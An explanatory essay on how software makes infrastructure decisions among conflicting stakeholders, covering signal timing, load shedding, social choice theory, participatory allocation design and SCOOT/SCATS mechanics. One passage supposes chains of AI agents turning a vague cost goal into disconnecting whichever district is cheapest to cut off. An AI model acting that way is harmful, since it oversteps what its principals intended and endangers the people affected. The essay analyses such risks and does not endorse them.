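# Handing infrastructure decisions to software when stakeholders disagree

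## What does it mean to hand an infrastructure decision to software?

The organisations that run roads, power grids, airspace and warehouses now leave many routine decisions to software. Programs set the timing of traffic lights, choose which customers lose electricity when supply runs short, reroute aircraft and assign deliveries to drivers. Some only recommend an action to a person, while others act by themselves thousands of times a day. Most of the decisions are small, but nearly all favour some people over others, because people compete for limited road space, electricity and working hours. Delegation here means giving a system the task of choosing, whether or not a person must approve the choice.

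A late bus approaches a London junction while the light is green. The signal system detects the bus, calculates that the light will turn red before it arrives, and holds the green for a few more seconds. A dozen drivers on the side street and the people at the crossing wait slightly longer. On a normal day, nobody on the street or in an office makes that choice.

The operator is the organisation that runs the infrastructure and its software. Here it is Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, whose network has around 6,400 signal sites (TfL, 2024). The supervisors watch the software at work and can step in. They sit in a control centre that TfL's *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management* describes as open around the clock. The stakeholders are everyone whose interests the decision affects, whether or not they have a say in it, including bus passengers,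 drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and a shopkeeper waiting for a van.

The software also has an objective, the quantity it is designed to maximise or minimise. London's older system, SCOOT, was designed to minimise vehicle delay and stops. ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, describes SCOOT's successor, FUSION, as optimising for the needs of all road users. The switch changed policy as much as software, and TfL made it after conceding that SCOOT was struggling to serve everyone.

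A weight in an objective is the number that sets how much one group's gain or loss counts. Suppose that holding the green for 8 seconds spares the bus a 50-second red but makes 12 cars, with one person in each, and 6 people at the crossing wait 8 seconds longer. If the objective counts vehicles, the pedestrians have a weight of zero. The gain is 1 × 50 = 50 vehicle-seconds and the loss is 12 × 8 = 96, so the light goes red. If the objective counts people, and the bus carries 40, the same traffic gives a gain of 40 × 50 = 2,000 person-seconds and a loss of (12 + 6) × 8 = 144, so the light stays green.

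Constraints, overrides and fallback states limit what the sum decides. A constraint is a limit the software may not cross, however much doing so would improve the objective. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*, templates for agencies buying signals that adjust to traffic, include a minimum and a maximum length for each green phase, both set by the agency. A stream of late buses therefore cannot hold the side street at red indefinitely. An override replaces the software's choice, as when an approaching fire engine triggers a green light in its direction. FHWA (2012) lists emergency vehicles and railways among the cases to plan for. If the adaptive software fails or someone pauses it, the junction needs a fallback state, a simpler mode that the operator has tested in advance, such as an ordinary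 timed plan.

### Degrees of delegation

The bus case is at one end of a range, and the advisory system is at the other. An advisory system recommends an action, which takes effect only if a person adopts it. The standard description of the steps in between comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people operate remote undersea vehicles with varying amounts of computer help. Its ten-level scale of automation spread to other fields. *Automation* (FAA, 2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, gives a plain-language version. The ten levels reduce to four degrees of delegation, plus no delegation.

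| Degree | Levels on the scale | The late bus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1: the software gives no help | A controller watches the cameras and times the light by hand |
| Software advises | 2–4: it offers all the options, a few, or one | A screen suggests 8 more seconds of green; the controller sets them or does not |
| Software acts after approval | 5 | The controller presses "accept" and the software holds the green |
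| Software acts unless vetoed | 6: it allows a limited time for a veto | The software announces the extension and proceeds unless the controller refuses in time |
| Software acts alone | 7–10: it reports afterwards always, on request, when it calculates a need to, or not at all | The green stays on |

Four of the ten levels differ only in what the supervisor hears afterwards. For the person at the crossing they are the same.

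A single number also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Sheridan helped to revise the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In that paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argued that designers can automate each function to a different level. A utility might automate all of the measuring and forecasting but leave the decision to cut power to an engineer. The engineer would then see the grid only as the software presents it, though the software's role would look modest and advisory on the old scale.

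Under the FAA standard, when risk and uncertainty are high, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) accept full automation for some very risky work in critical infrastructure, such as balancing load on a grid within milliseconds, because people are physically too slow to do it. They require built-in safety limits and fallback mechanisms for such work, and explicit human approval for high-consequence steps that can wait, such as restoring service after an outage. They also describe a "human-in-command" role, absent from the 1978 scale, in which people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds beforehand and the software acts within them. Their case rests on standards and crisis research rather than on trials, but they are right that if nobody can approve an action as it happens, people have to exercise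 any judgement beforehand, by setting the objective and the constraints.

The person with formal authority over a decision may not be the one with the most influence on it. Suppose a controller has ten seconds to accept or reject a single suggestion, and no information except what the same software supplies. The controller has the formal authority, but whoever designed the suggestion has most of the influence, especially since people tend to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough (automation bias). Conversely, adaptive traffic signals act without human approval, but an engineer may have settled much of the outcome years before. For example, the FHWA templates include a requirement that the software hold queues of vehicles at locations the user specifies, so whoever enters those locations decides which street gets the standing traffic.

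Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for a government's mistake of attaching accountability to the visible output when the real discretion lies earlier, in the objectives and weights. He is persuasive about where the discretion lies, but it need not be hidden there. In its templates, the FHWA asks the agency to write down its objectives, record the outcome of discussions with stakeholders, and address the document to elected officials and non-technical readers as well as engineers. These steps don't guarantee that many residents will take part in discussions about cycle lengths.

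### One or many

So far the operator has figured as a single body with a single program. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, offer a way of describing the messier cases. Their subject is the risk of human extinction from AI, a long way from bus priority, but their scheme for counting the parties carries over. They ask how many human stakeholders delegate, and to how many AI systems:

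- **Single/single:** a warehouse owner uses one scheduling program.
- **Single/multi:** a utility runs separate programs for forecasting demand and for controlling voltage.
- **Multi/single:** several towns share one signal system.
- **Multi/multi:** each airline has its own scheduling software, and all of it has to work alongside the software of air traffic control.

An institution can count as one stakeholder if it is united enough for the system to treat it as one person. A city is not united enough if its bus and roads departments want different timings.

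Critch and Krueger argue that people need three capacities to delegate successfully. Comprehension means understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction means conveying to the system what it should do. Control means keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for instance by shutting the system down. A stop switch that works only when the software correctly interprets the request is a form of instruction, so it may fail when control is needed.

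Critch and Krueger expected one-to-one arrangements to gain more stakeholders and more systems, because outsiders will want a share in any powerful system, its creators may disagree over how to use it, the creators can sell copies, and rivals can build their own. Infrastructure involves several parties from the start. The FHWA templates have a standard entry for signals that several agencies own, operate or maintain, and another for bodies such as transit agencies and fire departments whose work depends on the signals. Buyers can also select an improvement that involves overcoming the institutional boundaries that keep neighbouring signals from working together. Once each of those neighbours has its own adaptive software, the systems also respond to one another's effects.

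Critch and Krueger's scheme counts only the stakeholders who delegate, so it leaves out the pedestrian at the crossing, who has delegated nothing. The London system can look like single/single delegation to the firm that supplies the software, with TfL as the client, but to the pedestrian it looks like someone else's machine making decisions about people who never delegated them. The three capacities are also unevenly spread. TfL's engineers have some measure of each, while the pedestrian has no control and can give only a very limited instruction, by pressing a button.

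### What is at stake, and why operators delegate anyway

Extending one green light matters little, but a small change to a weight in the software can take effect at thousands of junctions every few minutes, and people who live off the main road repeatedly lose seconds as a result.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists criticality and reversibility among the characteristics that should govern how much authority to hand over, and recommends stricter limits on tasks whose effects nobody can undo. A traffic signal can make up for a long red light in the next cycle. Load shedding, the deliberate cutting of some customers' electricity to keep the whole grid from failing, can do lasting harm, because medicines in a pharmacy's refrigerator may spoil before the operator restores power.

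None of the eleven task characteristics in that framework covers whether the people affected by a decision can refuse its effects, which may be the most important characteristic for infrastructure. A shopper can ignore a recommendation, but a household cannot switch to a different local grid for the afternoon, and a driver cannot choose to obey a competing set of traffic lights. Sometimes the operator cannot easily stop using the system either. Critch and Krueger warn that switching a system off stops being politically viable once it is deeply embedded in something like food distribution.

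Operators still delegate, mostly for mundane reasons. The deciding factor on the grid is speed, as the millisecond case shows, while in traffic it is volume, since no city could staff 6,400 sites with people approving each change of light. Cost is the next reason. The FHWA templates list benefits a buyer might seek, including automating routine processes so that staff get more done and keeping signal timings current between periodic manual revisions. The last reason is consistency, since a program applies the same rule at any hour, even when the rule includes a badly chosen weight.

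The realistic alternative to adaptive traffic software is usually a fixed timetable, not a police officer on the corner. The FHWA templates describe fixed peak-hour plans that start too early and end too late because older equipment cannot detect when the rush begins. Compared with those plans, the gains from adaptive software seem real. TfL credits SCOOT with keeping delay 13 per cent lower than it would otherwise be, and Traffic Technology Today reports TfL's estimate that improvements to FUSION could cut delays by up to a further 14 per cent. Both figures come from TfL, the operator, and they are totals that don't show whether pedestrians wait less.

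### Rules, learning and agents

The degree of delegation is separate from the software's sophistication. A decades-old timer that changes a traffic light every 60 seconds acts alone, at the top of the scale, while a sophisticated forecasting model may only advise. The type of software still matters because it affects how well people can understand and instruct the system.

Rule-based automation follows instructions and formulas that people wrote. London's bus priority system, for example, favours late buses at traffic signals. According to Bus-News' *TfL unveils 5 year plan to improve bus journeys and reduce congestion*, 2,080 signals have the technology, and by 2030 TfL wants it at all 3,500 signals that buses pass through. An engineer who disagrees with a result can, in principle, find the line responsible and change it. Adaptive signals can also be rule-based. Santoro fairly cites the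 AI-enabled signals of Los Angeles and New York as a form of delegated authority, but a signal can adjust without learning. Its controller can recalculate the timings every cycle with a formula that nobody has changed in years.

A learning system derives its rule from examples. Traffic Technology Today reports that TfL is expanding its use of cameras that use AI to distinguish pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users, taxis and heavy goods vehicles. For now the cameras collect data alongside the signal system, but TfL expects FUSION to be able to use AI sensors in later phases. When that happens, a recognition error will act like a change in the weight given to a road user. If the camera misses a wheelchair user at the kerb, the system will leave her delay out of its total. No line of code will have excluded her, so the operator would have to find the fault by testing.

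Language-model agents go further. They are built on the kind of model behind chatbots, and they take a goal in ordinary language, plan the steps and carry them out with other software. Tomašev and colleagues point to businesses that already use them to automate workflows, often with one agent dividing a job among several others. There are fewer examples from city government. Santoro's fullest example, a platform that sets its own intermediate objectives across traffic, energy and policing, is hypothetical.

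Agents are easier to instruct because anyone can type a goal, but their actions are harder to understand because they choose the steps themselves. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about chains in which one agent passes a task to a second and the second to a third, each complying with any request that does not break an explicit rule. "Keep costs down this afternoon" could reach the program that controls the switches as an order to disconnect whichever district is cheapest to disconnect. Tomašev and colleagues propose building agents that question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it, though there may not be time for this on a grid that must respond within milliseconds.

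## Can conflicting interests be combined into one objective?

Software can combine almost any conflicting interests into one objective if someone expresses each group's benefit as a number and chooses a formula for merging the numbers. Choosing the formula settles much of the dispute, and data about the groups cannot show which formula is right.

Suppose a city is choosing between three plans for a main road. Plan A would give bus passengers a benefit of 10, drivers 9 and the residents of a side street 1. Plan B would give them 6, 6 and 5, and plan C 9, 7 and 3. Assume for the moment that the numbers share a common scale. With b for a group's benefit and w for its weight, the main rules give these scores:

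| Rule | What the software maximises | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (all weights 1) | w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ | 20 | 17 | 19 | A |
| Largest minimum | the smallest of b₁, b₂, b₃ | 1 | 5 | 3 | B |
| Product | b₁ × b₂ × b₃ | 90 | 180 | 189 | C |
| Weighted sum under a constraint | the same sum, among plans that give every group at least 3 | excluded | 17 | 19 | C |

The sum with equal weights is the utilitarian rule. Economists call the largest-minimum rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society rather than decisions such as road layouts. The product rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. It favours balanced plans, because a plan that leaves any group with nothing scores zero. Each plan wins under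 at least one rule, even though the forecasts stay the same, so choosing the rule determines which plan wins.

Pareto efficiency can rule out some plans, but it can't decide between A, B and C. A plan is Pareto-efficient if no alternative makes one group better off without making another worse off. The test would eliminate a plan D with benefits of 5, 6 and 4, because plan B is better for two groups and no worse for the third. But any move between A, B and C hurts some group, so all three pass. The more groups there are, the fewer plans the test eliminates, because even a bad plan passes if every alternative would make at least one group worse off.

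Weighting the groups doesn't remove the choice either. If bus passengers and drivers each keep a weight of 1 while the weight of the side-street residents rises, plan A wins until the residents' weight reaches 1.5, plan C wins between 1.5 and 2, and plan B wins above 2. A consultant who knew which plan the mayor wanted could choose a plausible weight that makes it win.

The sum also depends on the units used for each group's benefits. If someone measures the residents' benefits in units ten times smaller, so that their scores become 10, 50 and 30, the sum switches from plan A to plan B, while the product still favours C. The product depends instead on where zero is set. If the planners decide that the existing road already provides one unit of each group's benefit and subtract it, the products become 0, 100 and 96, and B wins. Nash's theory defines zero as what each party gets if the talks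 fail, but residents of a side street have no such alternative, because the city will build something whether they agree or not.

### The argument for adding up

The best-known defence of the weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among risky prospects, such as a 10 per cent chance of a blackout, are consistent in the way that expected-utility theory requires. A number for each outcome can then represent them, and the person prefers the prospect with the higher average.
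2. The preferences of the group, or of an operator acting for it, are consistent in the same way.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify working only with weighted sums when an AI system's decisions affect many people.

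Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Some could even be negative unless the third premise is strengthened so that the group must also share any unanimous preference. The theorem also does not establish that the numbers measure how well a person's life is going. They summarise how the person chooses under risk, and someone who chooses cautiously may not be in greater need.

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that requiring the operator to be consistent about risk is more contentious than it seems. Suppose a utility must cut power to either the east or the west of a town, and considers the two cuts equally bad. Under Harsanyi's premises, it must then also be indifferent between cutting the east for certain and tossing a coin to decide. Most people in the east would say the coin toss is fairer. Anyone who agrees with them has to reject the second premise, and without that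 premise the theorem no longer holds.

### Whose loss is bigger?

To set the weights, someone has to compare one person's loss with another's, and no observable choice shows how the two compare. A nurse and a shopper may both dislike a ten-minute delay, and each can say what they would give up to avoid it, but neither can experience the other's loss to compare them. Operators therefore use something they can measure instead. Counting minutes treats the nurse and the shopper alike, while counting what people would pay gives more influence to those with more money. The value of lost load, which is the price grid planners put on electricity that customers do not receive, has the same problem.

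*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, to the training of AI systems. Asking each person to choose once between two options doesn't show how strongly they prefer one over the other. If the responses split evenly, the population may be nearly indifferent, or it may contain two camps that both care intensely.

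Halpern and colleagues report that richer questions (two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three) can reveal the mix of preferences in a population under certain assumptions about how people answer. The time someone takes to answer also provides information. But the standard models infer the strength of a preference partly from consistency, so a person who always gives the same answer counts as caring more than one who wavers, even though decisive people don't always have more at stake.

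### Counting rankings instead

A city could avoid comparing losses by asking only for rankings and holding a vote. Suppose three residents rank three uses for a strip of road:

- **Ana:** bus lane, cycle lane, parking.
- **Ben:** cycle lane, parking, bus lane.
- **Chloe:** parking, bus lane, cycle lane.

Ana and Chloe prefer the bus lane to the cycle lane. Ana and Ben prefer the cycle lane to parking. Ben and Chloe prefer parking to the bus lane. Each resident has a coherent ranking, but the majority's preferences are circular, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

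The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Take at least two voters and at least three options, and ask for a rule with these properties:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It produces a complete group ranking without cycles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what else is on the list.

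Arrow showed that only a dictatorship has all four: the group ranking follows one voter's strict preferences, whatever the others want.

Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count, a common alternative, fails because the result between two options can depend on which others are on the list. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. If Chloe moves away, the cycle lane wins with 3 points, against 2 for the bus lane and 1 for parking. If parking is then taken off the list, the two lanes tie at 1 point each, even though neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about them. The official who drafts the list therefore has some of the power that the vote was supposed to share out.

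Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it does not prove that no group decision can be fair, although people often cite it as proof. If benefits are comparable between people, a weighted sum of them can satisfy the corresponding conditions, so Arrow's result does not contradict Harsanyi's. The theorem also requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real disputes may involve only some of them. For example, if the only question is how long the longest red light should be, and everyone prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, the median ideal beats any other length in a majority vote.

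When a cycle arises, a lottery is one way to treat the options even-handedly. Halpern and colleagues describe "maximal lotteries", which set the probabilities so that no other option or mixture of options would be expected to win a majority comparison against the lottery. For the three residents, each use of the road would have a one-in-three chance. This might suit a decision that recurs every day better than one that involves permanent construction.

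### Reasons to misreport

The examples so far assume that stakeholders report their benefits and rankings honestly. Under the plain sum, the side-street residents could claim a benefit of 9 from plan B instead of the true 5, which would raise its total to 21 and make it beat plan A. Under the largest minimum, a group can gain by understating its benefits. The bus passengers could get plan A by claiming that plans B and C would not benefit them at all.

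Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a voting rule picks a single winner from people's rankings, accepts any rankings, and allows at least three options to win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or some voter can sometimes gain by lying. The theorem does not imply that people will lie, or that they will know which lie would help.

As with Arrow's theorem, the exceptions are useful. Suppose three neighbourhoods want signal cycles of 60, 75 and 90 seconds. If the operator takes the average, the neighbourhood that wants 90 can claim to want 200 and push the result from 75 to about 112. If the operator takes the median, the result stays at 75 and the neighbourhood gains nothing by exaggerating.

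Another exception is to pick a person at random and do what that person wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their model, this lottery gives nobody a reason to lie. They also prove that the loss it can cause has no upper limit. The worst case is a small group with a lot to lose facing a majority with a mild preference the other way, which could describe people on home dialysis and neighbours who would like to keep their air conditioning on. The loss was limited in the four sets of real preferences they studied, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley dilemmas and chatbot answers.

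Payments are another possibility. Critch and Krueger point to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which each bidder pays for the loss their bid imposes on others, and honest bidders do not regret their bids. An airline might accept such a scheme for landing slots, but among households it would again favour whoever could afford to bid. Operators can also use vehicle detectors or electricity meters instead of asking people, who may exaggerate their needs, but these devices can't record why someone needs to arrive on time.

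### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to what will happen. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what a machine should do for two owners who disagree about both the facts and what they want. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the answer with an example about a cake.

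Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy before they see the cake, but the robot cannot arrive at it by maximising a sum of their values with a fixed weight on each person's.

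The general result is that a policy which is Pareto-efficient by the owners' own lights must keep adjusting their priority. Each owner's current priority is

*starting weight × the probability that the owner's beliefs gave to what the machine has observed.*

The machine evaluates each owner's prospects using that owner's beliefs, and shifts weight towards whoever predicted better. Suppose two towns share a traffic-control system and start with equal weights. One town puts the chance of congestion on the bridge on any given Friday at 80 per cent, and the other puts it at 40 per cent. Each congested Friday doubles the first town's weight relative to the second's, so after three in a row the ratio is 8 to 1 in the first town's favour.

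The mathematics is sound, but the bet is flawed as a principle for public infrastructure. When the robot opens the box, one owner gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Sharing would have produced a total of 40, whereas the bet produces 30 whatever the colour. Alice and Bob agreed to it only because each expected to win, and one of them was wrong. Critch and Russell note that the bargain works only if both owners are still willing to honour it after the bets have settled. They also assume that both know the policy and each other's beliefs in advance.

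If a town council signed such a contract, an official's poor forecasts would make its residents' delays count for less. The residents would have reason to object even if the council had understood the terms. For a shared public system, it seems better to agree on a forecasting method first and not let the weights depend on whose forecasts prove accurate.

### A rule that stakeholders helped to build

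412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted software to take over some of the work. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year in which the charity's stakeholders helped to write the allocation rule.

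The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since their last delivery. Software then fitted a personal set of weights to each participant's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten preferred the fitted model and five preferred their own rule.

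For each new donation, the participants' models rank the eligible organisations and a Borda count merges the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice, so the system is advisory.

Someone still had to set weights, but for each group's votes instead of for the factors. All but one of the participants wanted unequal influence. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the vote to the staff, 24 per cent to the recipient organisations, 19 per cent to the volunteers and 11 per cent to the donors. Since only three staff members took part, each had about 15 per cent of the vote, compared with 3 per cent for each of the eight recipient organisations.

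Lee and colleagues then ran the rule on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index was 42, compared with 68 for the dispatchers' choices (0 means every organisation gets the same, and 100 means one gets everything). The half of the organisations that received least got about 20 per cent of the donations instead of about 5. More food went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Staff had worried that a more equal distribution would mean longer drives, so part of the conflict they saw between fairness and efficiency came from habit.

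These are good results, but they don't isolate the effect of participation. Lee and colleagues compared their rule with dispatchers and random allocation, but not with an algorithm that the staff alone had designed, which might have done as well. A replay of old data can't show whether volunteers would accept the new trips, and the charity had not yet started using the system. The people who eat the food took no part, and the staff of recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white.

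The sessions also raised doubts about whether people have fixed preferences for software to collect. One manager prioritised poorer areas when she wrote general rules but travel time when she compared specific cases, and she kept the version based on cases. A volunteer who saw the other models thought the algorithm was fair, but trusted the charity less after learning how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access.

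Food rescue may also have been an easy case. When Wojtowicz and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that nearly all participants wanted to favour poorer areas and shorter trips, and mostly differed in how strongly. A street where one group wants parking and another wants it gone would be a harder test, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their method would work among polarised groups.

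### Voting rules inside trained models

An operator that uses a language-model agent also adopts a weighting of people's preferences that it did not choose. Developers commonly train such models by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. They fit a scoring function to these choices, then adjust the model to score highly. When people disagree, the scoring function has to favour some of them over others.

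Halpern and colleagues explain that, in an idealised version of this process, the scores rank answers exactly as a Borda count would. If the developer first reduces each comparison to the majority's verdict, a step that looks like data cleaning, the voting rule becomes Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general point that developers are already using a voting rule, often without intending to. One alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, a newer training method that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) links to the maximal lotteries described above.

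The hidden Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with strong support and strong opposition. Adding several near-identical versions of one proposal can also change the scores of the others. When the scoring function has to generalise from a limited set of features, it can rank an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. Halpern and colleagues attribute this to fitting one set of parameters to all the comparisons at once. If most of the data push the parameters one way, the fitted function may contradict a unanimous judgement about a less common feature.

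In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model of the same training, the average effect on people's welfare is the same as if the system picked one of the human raters at random for each question and followed that person's choice. The makeup of the rating pool therefore determines how much weight each interest gets.

Operators can test for such effects from outside. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating a whole AI system as a voting rule and checking its behaviour against the standard axioms. One axiom, anonymity, requires the result to stay the same if two people swap preferences. A utility could swap the data of two similar districts and check whether the software's decisions for them swap too. Some failures would be deliberate, as when one district contains a hospital, but the utility would have to explain them.

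### Rights as constraints

Any rule that adds up benefits allows many small gains to outweigh one large loss. If a million drivers each save one second, the total is 278 hours. In an unweighted sum, that is enough to justify delaying one wheelchair user by an hour a day for nine months. Giving her time ten times the weight only raises the number of drivers needed to ten million.

The case for rights is that some losses should not be offset by gains to other people. A constraint that guarantees everyone enough time to cross, or forbids cutting off a hospital, holds however many people would gain from breaking it. It doesn't require anyone to calculate how many seconds of driving equal a missed crossing. It is also easier to understand and check than a weight, and harder for interested parties to shift by exaggerating how much they would benefit.

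Protecting some people still leaves others worse off. In the road example, a guarantee of at least 3 for every group replaces plan A with plan C and lowers total benefit by one unit. A guarantee of 4 leaves only plan B and lowers it by three. In a power shortage, if a utility has to cut total use by 10 per cent and exempts customers who use 40 per cent of the electricity, everyone else must cut their use by about 17 per cent. Some of those customers may be nearly as vulnerable as the exempt ones.

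Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising a weighted sum with a minimum benefit for each person gives the same result as maximising an ordinary weighted sum with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The guarantee of 3 in the road example has the same effect as raising the residents' weight to between 1.5 and 2. They also tested minimums on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Maximising the total left some of these people worse off than choosing between answers at random would have. Minimums protected them, but average welfare fell as the minimums rose, because accommodating a small number of people greatly reduced the benefit to others.

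A constraint is a kind of weight that changes with the situation. It adds nothing when everyone is above the minimum, and as much as necessary when someone is about to fall below it. An engineer who sets a fixed weight has to guess in advance how bad the worst case will be. That seems a good reason to use constraints for severe and irreversible harms, and weights for sharing out ordinary delays.

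A strict ranking of values goes further than a minimum. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose that developers of automated vehicles rank values for each type of situation and specify when the vehicle must hand over control. This avoids setting an exchange rate between safety and speed, but under a strict ranking the smallest gain in the higher value outweighs any gain in the lower one. Rakow and colleagues also consider a looser target, such as putting the environment ahead of driving efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled, which again requires choosing a number.

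Guarantees can also conflict. If the city guarantees every group at least 6, none of the three plans qualifies, so the software has none to choose. The operator then needs a further rule for which guarantee to break first. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that the power to set minimums and weights is concentrated in whoever designs the system, and they leave open who that should be. Some proposals would give the job to public boards. Whoever does it should write down the order of the guarantees before a shortage or traffic jam occurs, because the software will then apply some order even if nobody chose one.

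## How does signal-control software decide who waits?

Signal-control software mostly divides up green time, and the methods differ in what they measure first. The choice of measurement matters a lot where, for example, a busy main road meets a quiet side road.

Suppose a car arrives on the main road every 4 seconds, and one car can leave either road every 2 seconds while its light is green. One cycle of the lights takes 80 seconds, with 50 seconds of green for the main road, 20 for the side road, and 10 of amber and all-red pauses. In each cycle, 20 cars arrive on the main road and 3 on the side road. Pedestrians cross the main road while the side road has green, so they wait at the same time as the side road's drivers.

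### Timetables

Under fixed timing, an engineer sets the cycle in advance from traffic counts. A common starting point is a formula that the British researcher F. V. Webster published in 1958. It gives the cycle length that roughly minimises the average delay per vehicle:

*C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)*

L is the time lost in each cycle, and Y is the sum of the shares of time each road needs to clear its traffic. The formula has no term for pedestrians. The main road needs 40 seconds in every 80 and the side road needs 6, so Y is 0.575 and the cycle length, C, is about 47 seconds. An 80-second cycle would suit heavier traffic.

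Fixed timing gives the side road a turn in every cycle, however busy the main road is. Nobody there waits more than 60 seconds unless the queue is too long to clear in one green light. Most US signals still ran on timers in 2022, according to Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*.

Google's Green Light uses Google Maps data to work out how cars move through a junction, then suggests changes to existing signal timings to the city's engineers. In October 2023 Google said that Green Light was in use at 70 junctions in 12 cities. The company's early estimates were that it could cut vehicle stops by up to 30 per cent and emissions at junctions by up to 10 per cent.

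### SCOOT and SCATS

SCOOT, which London is replacing, and SCATS, which the government of New South Wales developed in the 1970s, adjust the timings as traffic changes. Their exact workings are trade secrets, but Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *FairSCOSCA*, reconstructed the logic that the two share from published descriptions. It starts from the degree of saturation, which is the fraction of a green that traffic actually used:

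*degree of saturation = (green time − wasted green) / green time*

SCATS measures wasted green time with a detector at the stop line. It counts the seconds when the detector was empty during the green and subtracts the gaps that moving cars need between them. Suppose each car needs a 1-second gap. On the main road, the detector is empty for 30 of the 50 seconds of green, and 20 cars account for 20 of those, which leaves 10 wasted seconds and a degree of saturation of 0.8. On the side road, it is empty for 17 of the 20 seconds, and three cars account for 3 of those, which leaves 14 wasted seconds and a degree of saturation of 0.3.

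The software first adjusts the green split, which is each road's share of the green time. The road with the higher degree of saturation gains time in proportion to the difference. If the operator has set the system to shift 10 seconds for a difference of 1, the main road gains 5 seconds in the next cycle. The shifts shrink as the two roads' degrees of saturation converge, and stop when the main road has about 61 seconds and the side road 9. By then the longest wait on the side road has grown from 60 seconds to 71. A pedestrian needs 12 or 13 seconds to cross a 15-metre road, so the operator also has to set a minimum green longer than the cars need.

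The cycle length depends on the highest degree of saturation anywhere in the linked group of signals. In the reconstruction, the target is 0.9, and the software lengthens the cycle when saturation passes 0.925 and shortens it when saturation falls below 0.875. On its own, the example junction would get a shorter cycle. With a 50-second cycle, the side road's red would last about 45 seconds. But linked signals share one cycle length, so a jam several junctions away can keep the three drivers waiting.

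The offset is the delay between one junction's green and the next one's. If the junctions are 300 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 km/h, an offset of 22 seconds lets a group of cars reach the second light as it turns green. In the reconstruction, the software sets the offsets to help the most congested part of the main road.

This method has a built-in check on neglect. A road that already gets plenty of green time tends to have a low degree of saturation, which makes it harder to gain more. Riehl and colleagues think this is why the reconstructed system treated side roads better than some rivals did in their simulation, even though nobody designed it for fairness.

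Both systems are widely used, although the figures come from the organisations that own or sell them. According to its owner's brochure, SCATS runs at more than 65,000 junctions in over 200 cities. Riehl and colleagues say SCOOT is used in more than 350 cities, a figure they take from the company that sells it. These numbers show how many cities bought the systems but don't measure how long anyone waits.

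### Pressure and throughput

Max-pressure control has no fixed cycle. Every few seconds, each junction gives green to whichever set of movements has the highest pressure. In the version that the engineer Pravin Varaiya published in 2013, the pressure of a green phase is

*the sum, over the movements it releases, of s × (queue before the junction − queue after it).*

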